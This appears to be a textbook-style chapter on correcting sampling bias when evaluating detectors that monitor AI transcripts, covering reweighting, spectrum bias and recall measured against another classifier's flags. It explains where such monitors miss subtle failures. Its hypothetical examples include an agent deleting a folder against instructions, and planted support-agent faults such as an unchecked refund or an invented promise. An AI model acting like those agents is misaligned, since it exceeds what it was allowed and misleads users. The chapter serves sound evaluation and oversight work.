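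Solon and colleagues used the household survey to estimate the gap in earnings between black and white men with the same schooling and work experience. Black men earned 71% as much as white men without weights and 77% with them. If selection had depended only on race, schooling and experience, and the regression had the right form, the two figures should have agreed apart from noise. But the survey had chosen its extra families by income, with a concentration in the rural South, and neither income nor region was an input to the regression. Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted estimates, and a difference between them suggests that an input is missing or the model is wrong.

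When failures are rare, a hidden influence on selection can badly distort the estimated number of failures. Suppose reviewers still read 5,000 transcripts with shell access, but prefer those where the user complained, so that a failure is three times as likely to be picked as a sound transcript. They would find about 176 failures instead of 60. An analyst who doesn't know that complaints affected selection and applies a weight of 10 would estimate 1,760 failures with shell access and 2,160 in total, more than twice the true number.

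The remedy is to record whether the user complained and compute a separate review rate for each combination of complaint and shell access. This works if reviewers chose at random within each combination. Zadrozny similarly argues that when selection depends on both features and label, learning is hopeless unless the analyst has the variables that controlled selection, for unselected as well as selected examples. Selection by a detector's flag is often of this kind, since the detector may use information that nobody stored in $x$.

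The analyst can partly check the weights by comparing the weighted sample with all traffic on features that weren't used to compute them. If 3% of all conversations contain a complaint but 12% of the weighted sample does, selection also depended on something the weights don't account for. The check can't find a variable that nobody recorded.

Equal class shares in the training and test data also don't show that selection worked through $x$ alone. Fan and colleagues argue that they do, but the derivation assumes its conclusion. For example, a sample of 10,000 transcripts with ten failures matches the target's failure share of 0.1%. If reviewers had replaced the failures without shell access with failures that had it, the share would still be 0.1%, but the sample's failure rate given shell access would be wrong.

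### Estimated weights on partly labelled audio

In all these examples somebody knew the review rates. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested what happens when an analyst has to estimate the weights from the features. They used a neural network that identifies the kind of place where a recording was made, and 1,620 ten-second recordings, 108 from each of 15 kinds of place. All the recordings had labels, so they knew the network's true accuracy. They then pretended that only some were labeled, using 14 sample sizes from 50 to 1,550, and repeated every experiment 500 times.

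They chose the recordings to label in five ways:

- at random;
- by uncertainty, taking those on which the network was least confident;
- by farthest traversal, repeatedly taking the recording least like those already chosen;
- by a version of farthest traversal that favours crowded regions;
- by clustering, taking the most central recording of each cluster.

They used the network's embedding of each recording as features, which is 100 numbers from its second-to-last layer. They estimated the weights in three ways. First, they trained a logistic regression to tell labelled recordings from the full pool and used its odds as weights. Second, they estimated the density of recordings in each set and divided one density by the other. Third, they compared distances to the nearest neighbours.

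| Selection | Unweighted accuracy | Effect of estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Right on average, with large variation between runs | Density and neighbour weights slightly too high at small budgets |
| Farthest traversal, both versions | Too low | Logistic weights came close to the truth with up to 300 labels; the other two fell short |
| Clustering | Biased | Logistic weights far too high; density and neighbour weights close to the truth |
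| Uncertainty | Biased | None of the three corrected it |

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues conclude that weighting "consistently" gives more realistic estimates. That is too generous, because the best method for one selection rule was the worst for another, and an analyst who didn't know the true accuracy could not tell which to trust. Lemberger and Panico advise against dividing one estimated density by another, because small errors in the denominator can cause very large errors in the weight. Yet here that method did better than the logistic weights under clustering.

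Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues also call random sampling highly unreliable because single runs vary so much. But that variation is easy to calculate, and with 100 random labels the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 5 percentage points. No comparable figure exists for the bias that remains after using estimated weights.

The failure under uncertainty sampling has a different cause from the one with hidden complaints. Selection did depend on $x$ alone, because the network computes its confidence from the same embedding that supplies the features. But the rule selected only the recordings with the lowest confidence. At small budgets, a high-confidence recording had no chance of selection, and no recording in the sample was similar enough to represent it. A developer who sends reviewers only the outputs with the lowest model confidence has the same gap in the data. Giving every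 other output a small, known chance of review would fill it.

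## Enrichment by classifier flag

In the running example, reviewers read every transcript that the detector flagged and a random 1% of the rest. Because the detector flags failures more often than sound transcripts, reviewers read 802 of the 1,000 failures but only 19,880 of the 999,000 sound transcripts, which made a failure about 40 times as likely to enter the sample. Selection depended on the flag, but the resulting sample resembles one selected by label, so class weights can seem like the right correction.

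But selection by label requires every failure to have the same chance of review. Here 800 failures had a chance of 1 and the other 200 had a chance of 0.01. The chances were equal among transcripts with the same flag:

$$P(s=1 \mid f, y) = P(s=1 \mid f)$$

Enrichment by classifier flag meets the condition for selection by features, with the flag as the feature. The detector computed the flag from the transcript before any reviewer reached a verdict, so the verdict did not influence it. The same is true when the detector is a language model asked whether the transcript is a failure. Its answer resembles a label, but it is still computed from the transcript and can be wrong.

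Selecting by flag is the same as selecting by label only if the detector flags all 1,000 failures and nothing else, in which case class weights would work. The errors below therefore come from the 200 missed failures and the 9,990 false alarms, which detector tests are meant to measure.

### Three corrections compared

Suppose one analyst uses the reviewed sample without weights. A second knows from another source that the true failure rate is 0.1% and applies class weights, so that each failure counts as 1.25 transcripts (1,000/802) and each sound transcript as 50.25 (999,000/19,880). A third weights each transcript by one divided by its selection probability, so a flagged transcript gets a weight of 1 and an audited one a weight of 100.

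| Quantity | Truth | No weights | Class weights | Inverse-probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.1% (supplied) | 0.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 99.75% | 99.75% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2% | 7.4% |

Class weights leave recall at 99.75% because they give every failure the same weight, which cancels out when recall is calculated. The two missed failures should count as 200. The false-positive rate also stays at 50%, because all non-failures share one weight.

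Class weights also spoil precision, the only detector figure that was right without weights. Reviewers read every flagged transcript, so the 9,990 false alarms they found are all there are. Class weights count them as 502,000, which lowers precision to 998 out of 503,000. Although the weights use a correct fact about the target, they give a worse set of figures than no weights at all.

Inverse-probability weighting gives correct estimates of all four on average, without using the failure rate as an input. The recall estimate is noisy because it depends on two audited failures, each with a weight of 100. It would have been 89% with one audited failure and 73% with three.

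As in the shell-access example, the odds correction for label selection makes the predictions worse here. A classifier with the flag among its inputs already gives correct probabilities, and the correction multiplies its odds by about 0.025. The predicted probabilities for all million transcripts then add up to about 26 failures.

### Two studies that sampled by score

Metzger (2026) applied this kind of weighting to real data in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* Three language models translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English, giving 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked them by a risk score based on how unusual the source passage was, how far the translation was from the other two models' versions, and how far it was from the source in an embedding space. The sample included the 500 riskiest translations and 500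 drawn from each of five lower-risk groups. Three stronger language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each sampled translation contained a major error.

| Risk group | Translations | Judged | Weight | Major errors found | Major errors, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 140 | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 17.6 | 23 | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 17 | 316 |
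| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 7 | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 18.6 | 11 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 18.6 | 9 | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | | 207 | 1,363 |

Major errors make up 6.9% of the raw sample and 2.9% of all translations after weighting. Errors of any severity make up 18.1% and 12.2%, respectively. The distortion is much milder than in the running example because errors are common and the score is a fairly weak detector.

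Weighting changes recall more. In the raw sample, 163 of the 207 major errors, or 79%, come from the riskiest 20% of translations. After weighting, the riskiest 20% holds only 40% of the major errors. A team that used the raw figure to decide how much to review would expect to catch about twice as many major errors as it actually would. Metzger reports the weighted 40% and warns against reading the raw percentages as rates for the whole corpus. The study's headline result, that a better score caught 81.6% of major errors in the top 10%, is for the enriched sample, so it may not hold for the full set.

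Within each risk group, Metzger balanced the sample across translation models and levels of source rarity "where possible". If that meant taking equal numbers from each instead of their natural shares, items in the same group had different chances of selection, and a single weight per group is only approximately right.

A sample selected by a classifier's flag can also be mislabelled as random. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examined a pool of 2,000 sentences used to test the Grievance Dictionary, a weighted word list that scores text for 22 warning signs of violence, such as grievance, desperation and planning. Half of the pool was supposed to be sentences with high dictionary scores, and the other half a random sample. But every sentence in the "random" half scored below 0.05, and 985 of the 1,000 scored exactly zero, so that half was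 a sample of sentences the dictionary had not flagged.

Three annotators, by consensus, marked at least one warning sign in 45.7% of the high-scoring half and 22.8% of the low-scoring half. The pooled rate of 34% and the dictionary's recall both depend on the choice to take 1,000 sentences from each group. Recall in the pool is 67%, because 457 of the 685 sentences with a warning sign come from the high-scoring half. If high-scoring sentences were 5% of all text, recall would be about 10%. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture "estimates no well-defined quantity" unless the analyst knows the inclusion probabilities.

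A new benchmark was built with 1,500 sentences drawn at random before anyone ran the dictionary, and annotators found a warning sign in 12.9% of them. That is lower than the rate in either half of the older pool, so no weighting of the two halves could have produced it. The older pool had no sentences with scores between 0.05 and 0.30. The new benchmark also used fresh sentences and showed annotators the whole post, so the two sets of rates shouldn't be combined.

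### When the detector uses information the learner lacks

Selection by classifier flag is selection by features only for an analyst who has the flag, or enough other information to work out the chance of review. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proves that a selected sample differs from its population by covariate shift if and only if selection is independent of the label given the features. Zadrozny had shown only the "if" direction. The same sample can therefore show covariate shift to an analyst whose features include the flag and a worse kind of shift to an analyst who has only the text.

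Suppose 1,000 transcripts have the same text features. The detector also uses account history, which the analyst doesn't have, and flags 100 of them because of it. Half of the flagged transcripts are failures, and so are 1% of the other 900. Reviewers read all the flagged transcripts and a random 1% of the rest.

| Group | Transcripts | Failures | Reviewed | Failures found (expected) | Weight | Weighted failures |
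|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for account history | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 100 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 59 | 109 | 50.09 | | 59 |

The true failure rate for this text is 5.9%, but the rate in the sample is 46%. Reviewers read 109 of the 1,000 transcripts, so an analyst who computes weights from the text alone gives each of the 109 a weight of 9.2. Equal weights can't change a proportion, so the estimate stays at 46%. Weighting by the inverse of the actual selection probabilities, which are 1 for flagged transcripts and 0.01 for unflagged ones, gives 5.9% on average. However, a single audit of nine unflagged transcripts will usually contain no failures, and the estimate will then be 5%.

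The error is a factor of $P(s=1 \mid x, y)/P(s=1 \mid x)$, the ratio that remains in Zadrozny's proof. Failures with this text had an 85% chance of review, compared with 10.9% for all cases with this text. The ratio is therefore 7.8, so the 5.9% failure rate becomes 46% among reviewed cases.

A learner trained on this sample has the same problem. Making the learner more flexible or adding data sampled the same way won't help, because 46% is the failure rate for this text in the sample. The developer can train with the weights of 1 and 100, and the learner will give 5.9%, the correct rate given only the text. Or the developer can add the flag to the inputs, and the learner will give 50% for flagged transcripts and 1% for the rest without any weights. The second method is more useful, but it works only if the detector also runs in deployment. Both methods require the developer to have stored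 the flag.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a similar case in medicine, where a model predicted acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Only tested patients had labels, and the chance of being tested depended on the recorded inputs and on another variable that the model never received. Compared with training without weights, weights estimated from the recorded inputs alone improved neither the ranking of patients nor the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. For comparison, the study also used weights based on the true testing probabilities, which took the extra variable into account during training while the model still predicted from the recorded inputs alone. A developer can likewise use account history in the training weights when it may use that history for sampling but not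 for scoring users.

Weights based on partial information about the selection correct only part of the bias. Some tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) found a faithfulness score of 50.7% over all questions and about 58% over the correctly answered ones. Weights based on the number of reasoning steps that the test could tamper with lowered the second score to 56.4%, closing 23% of the gap, and estimating the chance of a correct answer separately for each number of steps closed 34%. Harder questions have more steps, so the number of steps accounted for some of the link between correctness and faithfulness, but most of the link came from something else.

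Model activations are a less clear-cut case than account history because they are computed from the text. A learner that read the whole text well enough could in principle work out which transcripts a probe would flag, but one that is smaller than the monitored model, or that reads only a summary, probably couldn't. A developer can check by training a classifier to predict the flag from the learner's inputs. If the predictions are poor, the flag depends on information that the inputs lack, and weights based on those inputs can't be trusted.

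### Keeping transcripts according to the verdict

Enriched sets often go through more than one stage of selection. For example, a team might flag transcripts, review them, and then discard most of the sound ones to make a compact training set. Selection then depends on both the flag and the review verdict.

A transcript's chance of ending up in the final set is its chance of being reviewed times its chance of being kept once reviewed. Suppose the team in the running example keeps every failure and a random 10% of the sound transcripts.

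| Group | Chance of review | Chance of being kept | Product | Weight | Kept | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged sound | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Unflagged failures | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Unflagged sound | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 989 | 989,000 |

Apart from rounding, the weighted totals match those of the target, and recall is again 80% and precision 7.4%. Correcting for only one of the stages gives wrong estimates. Weights of 1 and 100 for the flag alone give the right recall, but a precision of 44% and a failure rate of about 1%. Weights of 1 and 10 for the verdict alone give back the reviewed sample, where recall is 99.75%.

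So selection can depend on the label itself and still be corrected. Horvitz and Thompson's proof places no limit on what the probabilities depend on, as long as they are known and above zero. Zadrozny requires the variables that control selection for every example, including the unselected ones, in order to estimate the probabilities. The verdict is one of those variables here, but a team that set the rates itself can do without it for the 979,318 transcripts that have none. The team needs a probability only for each transcript in the final set, and all of those have a verdict.

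Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe shifts in which both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ change as rarer than the others and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Flagging and then thinning, a routine way to build a training set, changes both. The team that built the dataset can correct the shift with four multiplications, but someone who receives only the finished dataset cannot correct it.

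The rule for keeping examples can be more elaborate than a fixed rate. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) studies learners whose current fit determines which examples they train on next. It discusses a related method, local case-control sampling, which Fithian and Hastie proposed in 2014 for data with a rare class. A preliminary model predicts each example's chance of failure, and the chance of keeping the example is the difference between that prediction and the true label. If the prediction is 7.4%, a failure has a 92.6% chance of being kept and a sound transcript has a 7.4% chance. Applying these rates to the flagged transcripts would leave about 741 of each. The examples the model predicts worst are the most likely to be kept, and every example's chance of being kept is known.

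To check the language-model judges, Metzger personally labelled 500 translations, chosen by combinations of risk score and the judges' verdict. For example, 80 had a high risk score and a verdict of major error, while 100 had a verdict of error but a score outside the top 20%. Each translation had already been selected in the first draw, so its overall probability of selection is the product of the probabilities at the two stages. The second probability is difficult to reconstruct because some translations fit several groups and could have been chosen through any of them. Metzger doesn't use this set to estimate error rates.

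### Correcting the odds after two stages

Predicted probabilities need a more general form of the odds correction:

$$\text{odds in target} = \text{odds in sample} \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y=0)}{P(s=1 \mid x, y=1)}$$

Under pure selection by label, the last factor is the ratio of the two keeping rates, which was 1/999 for the balanced sample. Under pure selection by features, it is 1 and no correction is needed. In the thinned set, it is 0.1 for both flagged transcripts (0.1/1) and unflagged ones (0.001/0.01). The flagging stage cancels out because it kept failures and sound transcripts with the same flag at the same rate. A classifier that takes the flag as an input learns failure odds of 800 to 999 for flagged transcripts. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 800 to 9,990, or a 7.4% probability of failure.

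The older correction, which replaces the sample's starting odds with the target's, would use a factor of 0.0025 here. This is 40 times too strong because the correction attributes the whole difference in failure share to thinning, when most of it came from flagging.

Tasche's 2022 paper gives an equivalent formula but says it has limited practical use, because estimating the chance of selection for each class requires labels for the unselected cases. This limitation applies to an outside analyst, but whoever chose the 10% doesn't need to estimate anything.

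### Factorizable joint shift

The weights in the thinned set, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, have a simple structure. Each is the product of a factor that depends on the flag (1 or 100) and one that depends on the verdict (1 or 10). The general name for this is *factorizable joint shift*, which means that the ratio of target to sample probabilities can be written as

$$\frac{P(x, y)}{Q(x, y)} = h(x)\, g(y)$$

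Covariate shift is the special case in which $g$ is constant, and prior shift is the one in which $h$ is constant. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, proves that every factorizable joint shift is a prior shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, and that every sequence of the two is factorizable. The result applies to any kind of label, including numerical ones. Flagging followed by thinning at a fixed rate per verdict is such a sequence, so the resulting shift is always factorizable.

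With two classes, the structure means that one multiplier corrects the odds for every transcript. In the thinned set it is 0.1. This multiplier can't be determined from unlabelled data. Suppose an analyst has the thinned set but doesn't know how it was selected, and also has a million unlabelled transcripts with their flags, of which 1.079% are flagged. Each row of the following table fits both datasets perfectly.

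| Multiplier for the odds | Chance of failure if flagged | Chance of failure if not flagged | Failure rate in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 44.5% | 0.20% | 0.68% |
| 0.1 (true) | 7.4% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.002% | 0.01% |

More unlabelled transcripts or richer features would not determine the failure rate. For two classes, Tasche (2022) proves that any failure rate strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with some factorizable shift, as long as the features never completely determine the label. Tasche (2023) makes a similar, more general point that joint distributions of features and labels with the same feature distribution can't be told apart without target labels, so the problem needs constraints.

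An analyst can always supply a constraint by assumption. Assuming covariate shift sets the multiplier to 1 and gives a failure rate of 0.68%, almost seven times too high. Assuming prior shift means taking the thinned set's recall of 99.75% and false-positive rate of 50.25% as true of the target. At least half of all transcripts should then be flagged, but only 1.079% are. Saerens and colleagues compared their method with an older one that adjusts the flagged share for recall and false positives. Here the older method would give a failure rate of about −99%, which shows that the prior shift assumption is wrong. The flagged share can't reveal an error in the covariate shift assumption, because any share is compatible with it.

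The 2026 paper generalises Saerens and colleagues' iterative method and finds a solution by constraining the shift so that $g$ equals the change in the label shares. Prior shift is a special case of this constrained shift. Tasche notes that the constraint doesn't always allow an exact fit. In the example, the iterations would push the estimated failure rate towards zero.

The shift no longer factorizes if the keeping rate for a verdict depends on the flag. Suppose the team keeps 10% of the flagged sound transcripts but 50% of the audited unflagged ones, because unflagged transcripts are scarce in the sample. The odds multiplier is then 0.1 for flagged transcripts and 0.5 for unflagged ones. Inverse-probability weighting works as before, using the new products of the sampling rates.

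The model in Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), *A generalized approach to label shift*, fits this case. They assume that the share of each class changes differently at different values of some feature, while examples with the same class and feature value are otherwise distributed the same way. In their illustration, a disease affects 40% of older people and 20% of younger people in one population, and 50% and 10% in another. With equal numbers of old and young, the overall rate is 30% in both, so a method that uses only the overall rate would detect no change. They prove that the odds correction works if it is done separately for each value of the feature. With the flag as that feature, a developer needs only the target's failure rates among flagged and unflagged transcripts.

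Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate those rates from unlabelled target data with another iterative method. The method depends on their assumption holding exactly and on a well-calibrated classifier, and these conditions are hard to meet when one of the rates is 0.02%. For a deployed detector, reviewing random samples of the flagged and unflagged transcripts is a more direct way to estimate the rates.

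### Choosing the weight

The table gives the valid weight for each way of choosing examples. Every weight assumes random selection within each group and some chance of selection for every group in the target. If nobody reviews unflagged outputs, no weight can correct for their absence.

| How examples were chosen | What stays as in the target | Valid weight | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|
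| At random | Everything | Equal weights | That the draw was random |
| By label | What failures and sound outputs look like, so recall and the false-positive rate | $P(y)/Q(y)$, or 1 / keeping rate for the class | The target's failure rate, or the keeping rates |
| By recorded features | The chance of failure given those features | $P(x)/Q(x)$, or 1 / review rate for the features | The mix of features in the target, or the review rates |
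| By flag, with the flag recorded | The chance of failure given the flag, so precision | 1 / review rate for that flag | Each output's flag, and the review rates for flagged and unflagged outputs |
| By flag, using information the analyst lacks, with the flag not recorded | Nothing the analyst can rely on | 1 / selection probability; weights from the analyst's features fail | The selection probability of each reviewed output |
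| By flag, then by verdict | What outputs look like, given both the flag and the verdict | 1 / (review rate × keeping rate) | The flag and verdict of each kept output, and the rates at both stages |

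## Failures the detector catches and failures it misses

Developers often test a new classifier on failures that their current detector caught, because those are the failures they have on file. But detectors catch obvious failures more often than hard ones, so the test is easier than deployment will be. Medical researchers call this *spectrum bias*, the error caused by testing on a different mix of easy and hard cases than occurs in use.

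### The medical origin

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after initial optimism about them. They reviewed a series of studies and found two main problems. Some studies covered too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is. In others, the test reading and the final diagnosis were not independent.

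Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test's measured accuracy depends on the range of patients. Many diseases are a matter of degree and every test has some error, so tests mostly misclassify people near the line between ill and well. A pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the very early stages of pregnancy.

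They also give a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. A study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% *sensitivity* (the medical word for recall) and 97% *specificity* (the share of healthy people who test negative). In the general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the clinic figures, but 50% according to the population figures. The doctor who calculates 78% has used the correct 10%, but the wrong sensitivity and specificity, because the clinic figures came from unusually clear cases.

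The effect also appears in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between a test's accuracy and how common the disease was in the sample. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis in which MRI scans for ruptured breast implants were 14 times more accurate in studies of patients with symptoms. The figure is presumably an odds ratio, since accuracy measured as a percentage couldn't rise that much.

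Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the variation is inherent in how tests work. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* keeps both terms, and the distinction is useful for AI detectors too. A detector that catches weapon instructions more often than invented citations shows a spectrum effect, which is not a mistake. Spectrum bias occurs when someone measures recall on one mix of failures and reports it as the recall for another.

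### Overt and subtle failures

Suppose the 1,000 failures in the running example consist of 750 overt ones, such as an agent deleting a folder against instructions, and 250 subtle ones, such as a plausible summary that omits a key finding. The detector flags 96% of the overt failures and 32% of the subtle ones, so it still catches 800 in total.

The developer now tests a candidate classifier that catches 95% of overt failures and 20% of subtle ones. We assume for now that the detector and the candidate err independently within each kind of failure, so the candidate is as likely to catch a subtle failure the detector missed as one the detector caught.

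| Kind | All failures | Flagged by the detector | Of those, caught by the candidate | Missed by the detector | Of those, caught by the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 750 | 720 | 684 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Subtle | 250 | 80 | 16 | 170 | 34 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 (87.5%) | 200 | 62.5 (31%) |

The candidate's recall is 87.5% on the failures the detector flags, but 76% on all failures. Subtle failures make up 25% of all failures, 10% of those the detector flags and 85% of those it misses.

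Class weights can correct a wrong failure rate, but they don't correct this error. Giving each of the 800 failures a weight of 1.25 brings the total to 1,000, but subtle failures are still 10% of it and recall is still 87.5%. Unequal thinning of citations and deletions caused the same error, but here the detector did the thinning and nobody recorded the rates.

### Shared errors

The size of the bias follows from a short formula. Let $f$ be 1 if the detector flags a failure, and $c$ be 1 if the candidate does. Recall on flagged failures is the share of failures that both flag, divided by the share that the detector flags. The share that both flag is the product of the two recalls plus the covariance of the two flags, so

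$$P(c=1 \mid f=1, y=1) = P(c=1 \mid y=1) + \frac{\text{Cov}(c, f \mid y=1)}{P(f=1 \mid y=1)}$$

In the example, 70% of all failures are flagged by both classifiers. If their flags were unrelated, the figure would be 80% × 76.25%, or 61%. Dividing the 9-point difference by 0.8 gives the bias, about 11 points.

So far, all of the covariance comes from both classifiers finding overt failures easier. It grows if they also share errors within one kind of failure. Suppose the candidate still catches 50 of the 250 subtle failures, but 40 of those 50 are among the 80 that the detector flagged. True recall is still 76%, but recall on flagged failures rises to 724 out of 800, or 90.5%. Two classifiers may well share errors in this way if they are built on similar language models or given similar instructions.

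The covariance can also be negative, and then the test on flagged failures underestimates a classifier's recall. For example, a specialist that catches half of the overt failures and 90% of the subtle ones has a recall of 60% on all failures but 54% on the flagged ones, far below the candidate's 87.5%. Yet of the 200 failures that the detector misses, the specialist would catch about 168 and the candidate only 62. A developer who tested only on failures the detector catches would therefore choose the wrong classifier to run beside it.

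### Training on the detector's catches

If the developer also trains the candidate on the 800 flagged failures, it trains on nine overt failures for every subtle one, instead of three. Only 80 of the flagged failures are subtle, and those are the ones that were easiest for the detector to catch.

The problem gets worse if the developer assumes that unflagged transcripts are sound and uses them as the sound examples in the training set. The transcripts wrongly labelled sound then include 170 subtle failures, and the candidate learns to predict whether a transcript is a failure that the detector catches, rather than whether it is a failure. The detector catches 32% of subtle failures, so if a type of text is a subtle failure half the time, only 16% of such transcripts carry a failure label, and the candidate learns a 16% chance of failure instead of 50%. For a type of text that is an overt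 failure half the time, it learns 48%.

Testing only on the failures the detector caught would hide the ones it missed. A candidate that copied the detector perfectly would score 100% on the flagged failures, although its true recall would be 80%.

The mix can also drift further each time the classifier is replaced. Only 6.6% of the failures that the 95%-and-20% candidate catches in deployment are subtle, so a third classifier trained on those failures would have an even smaller share of subtle ones in its training data.

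### Recall against another classifier's flags

Sometimes nobody reviews the flags, and one classifier's output is treated as the correct labels for another. Anthropic's *self-assessment* is a recent example. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model then outputs whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a human should look at it, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

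On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier (a language model instructed to look for harm) flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

The gap between 78% and 94% is a spectrum effect, so the overall figure of 78% depends on the share of conversations that are high-priority. If a quarter of them were, self-assessment would have flagged about 73% of the rest, and if half were, 62%.

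The stronger classifier can miss misuse and flag harmless conversations, so neither 78% nor 94% is the share of actual misuse that self-assessment catches. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains how errors in the reference used to judge a medical test distort the test's measured accuracy. The test looks less accurate than it is if its errors are independent of the reference's errors, and usually looks more accurate if the errors are correlated.

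Both effects can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose the running example's developer skips the human review and scores the candidate against all 10,790 of the detector's flags, of which 9,990 are false alarms and 800 are real failures. The candidate has a true recall of 76% and also has a false-positive rate of 1%. If its false alarms are independent of the detector's, it flags 700 of the 800 failures and about 100 of the false alarms, so its apparent recall is 7.4%. If it instead repeats 8,000 of the detector's false alarms, its apparent recall is 81%.

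Nothing suggests that Anthropic's reference classifier is anywhere near that noisy, and high-priority flags are probably more reliable than the rest. But the direction of the bias in the 78% is hard to guess. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. When self-assessment catches misuse that the reference classifier missed, the catch can't raise the 78%, and it counts as an error if the false-positive rate uses the same reference. On the other hand, misuse that both miss is left out of the calculation. The 78% is therefore good evidence of how well self-assessment can stand in for the more expensive reference classifier, but weaker evidence of how much misuse both miss.

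### Recall by kind of fault

One way around the problem is to plant the failures, so that every label is known. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent always follows the procedure, then copied its runs and inserted one fault into each copy. The test set had 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six kinds of fault. Four of the kinds, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

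A language model with 14 billion parameters judged every run under two set-ups. The first gave it only the customer's request and the final reply. The second gave it every step, with instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Number | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged when checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged (four kinds) | 200 | 55% | 100% |
| Agent stops early | 50 | 100% | 96% |
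| Agent adds an invented promise to the reply | 50 | 50% | 18% |
| Clean runs | 100 | 33% | 0% |

The 55% cannot reflect skill at detecting faults, because when a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge gets exactly the same input as it does for the clean run. Mohammadi found that it flagged the two equally often. It flagged some customer-service situations more than others, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Reports of recall for each kind of fault should therefore include the false-positive rate on matching fault-free transcripts.

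The step-checking judge has an overall recall of 86%, but that figure depends on the mix of faults Mohammadi chose. Recall would be 99% without the invented promises and 59% if they were half of all faults. The judge's 18% recall on invented promises is also an average, over four different sentences. It caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, 8 times out of 8, and the other three once in 42 combined attempts.

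Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote didn't help. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases, none of the three runs flagged anything. Runs of the same model share most of their errors here, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether a transcript is sound.

### When weighting by kind repairs the mix

As with the thinned citations and deletions, a developer who knows the true shares can restore the mix by giving each kind of failure its own weight. In the running example, each flagged overt failure gets a weight of 750/720, or 1.04, and each flagged subtle one gets 250/80, or 3.125. With these weights, the candidate's measured recall is 76%, which is correct.

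The repair relies on errors being independent within each kind. In the version where the candidate catches 40 of the 80 flagged subtle failures, the same weights give 84%, but the true figure is still 76%. The flagged subtle failures are the easier ones, so weighting them up only adds more easy cases.

In Mohammadi's study, the model that served as judge also drove the support agent through 60 episodes. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, all of them early stops, and the step-checking judge caught 6 of them. The judge had caught 44 of 50 early stops in a rerun of the planted faults. The seven real early stops it missed all ended with a reply that read like a resolution, which none of the planted ones did. Weighting by the label "early stop" would have predicted a recall of 88%, but the actual recall was 46%. Thirteen cases are too few to give a precise figure, and the rules couldn't detect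 two of the six kinds of fault, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

Finer categories would help but would leave fewer examples in each. The developer also can't get the true share of each category from the flagged failures, and needs a random audit of unflagged transcripts to estimate it. Inverse-probability weights on the audited failures then correct the mix on average without anyone having to define the kinds of failure, though the audit in the running example finds only about two failures.

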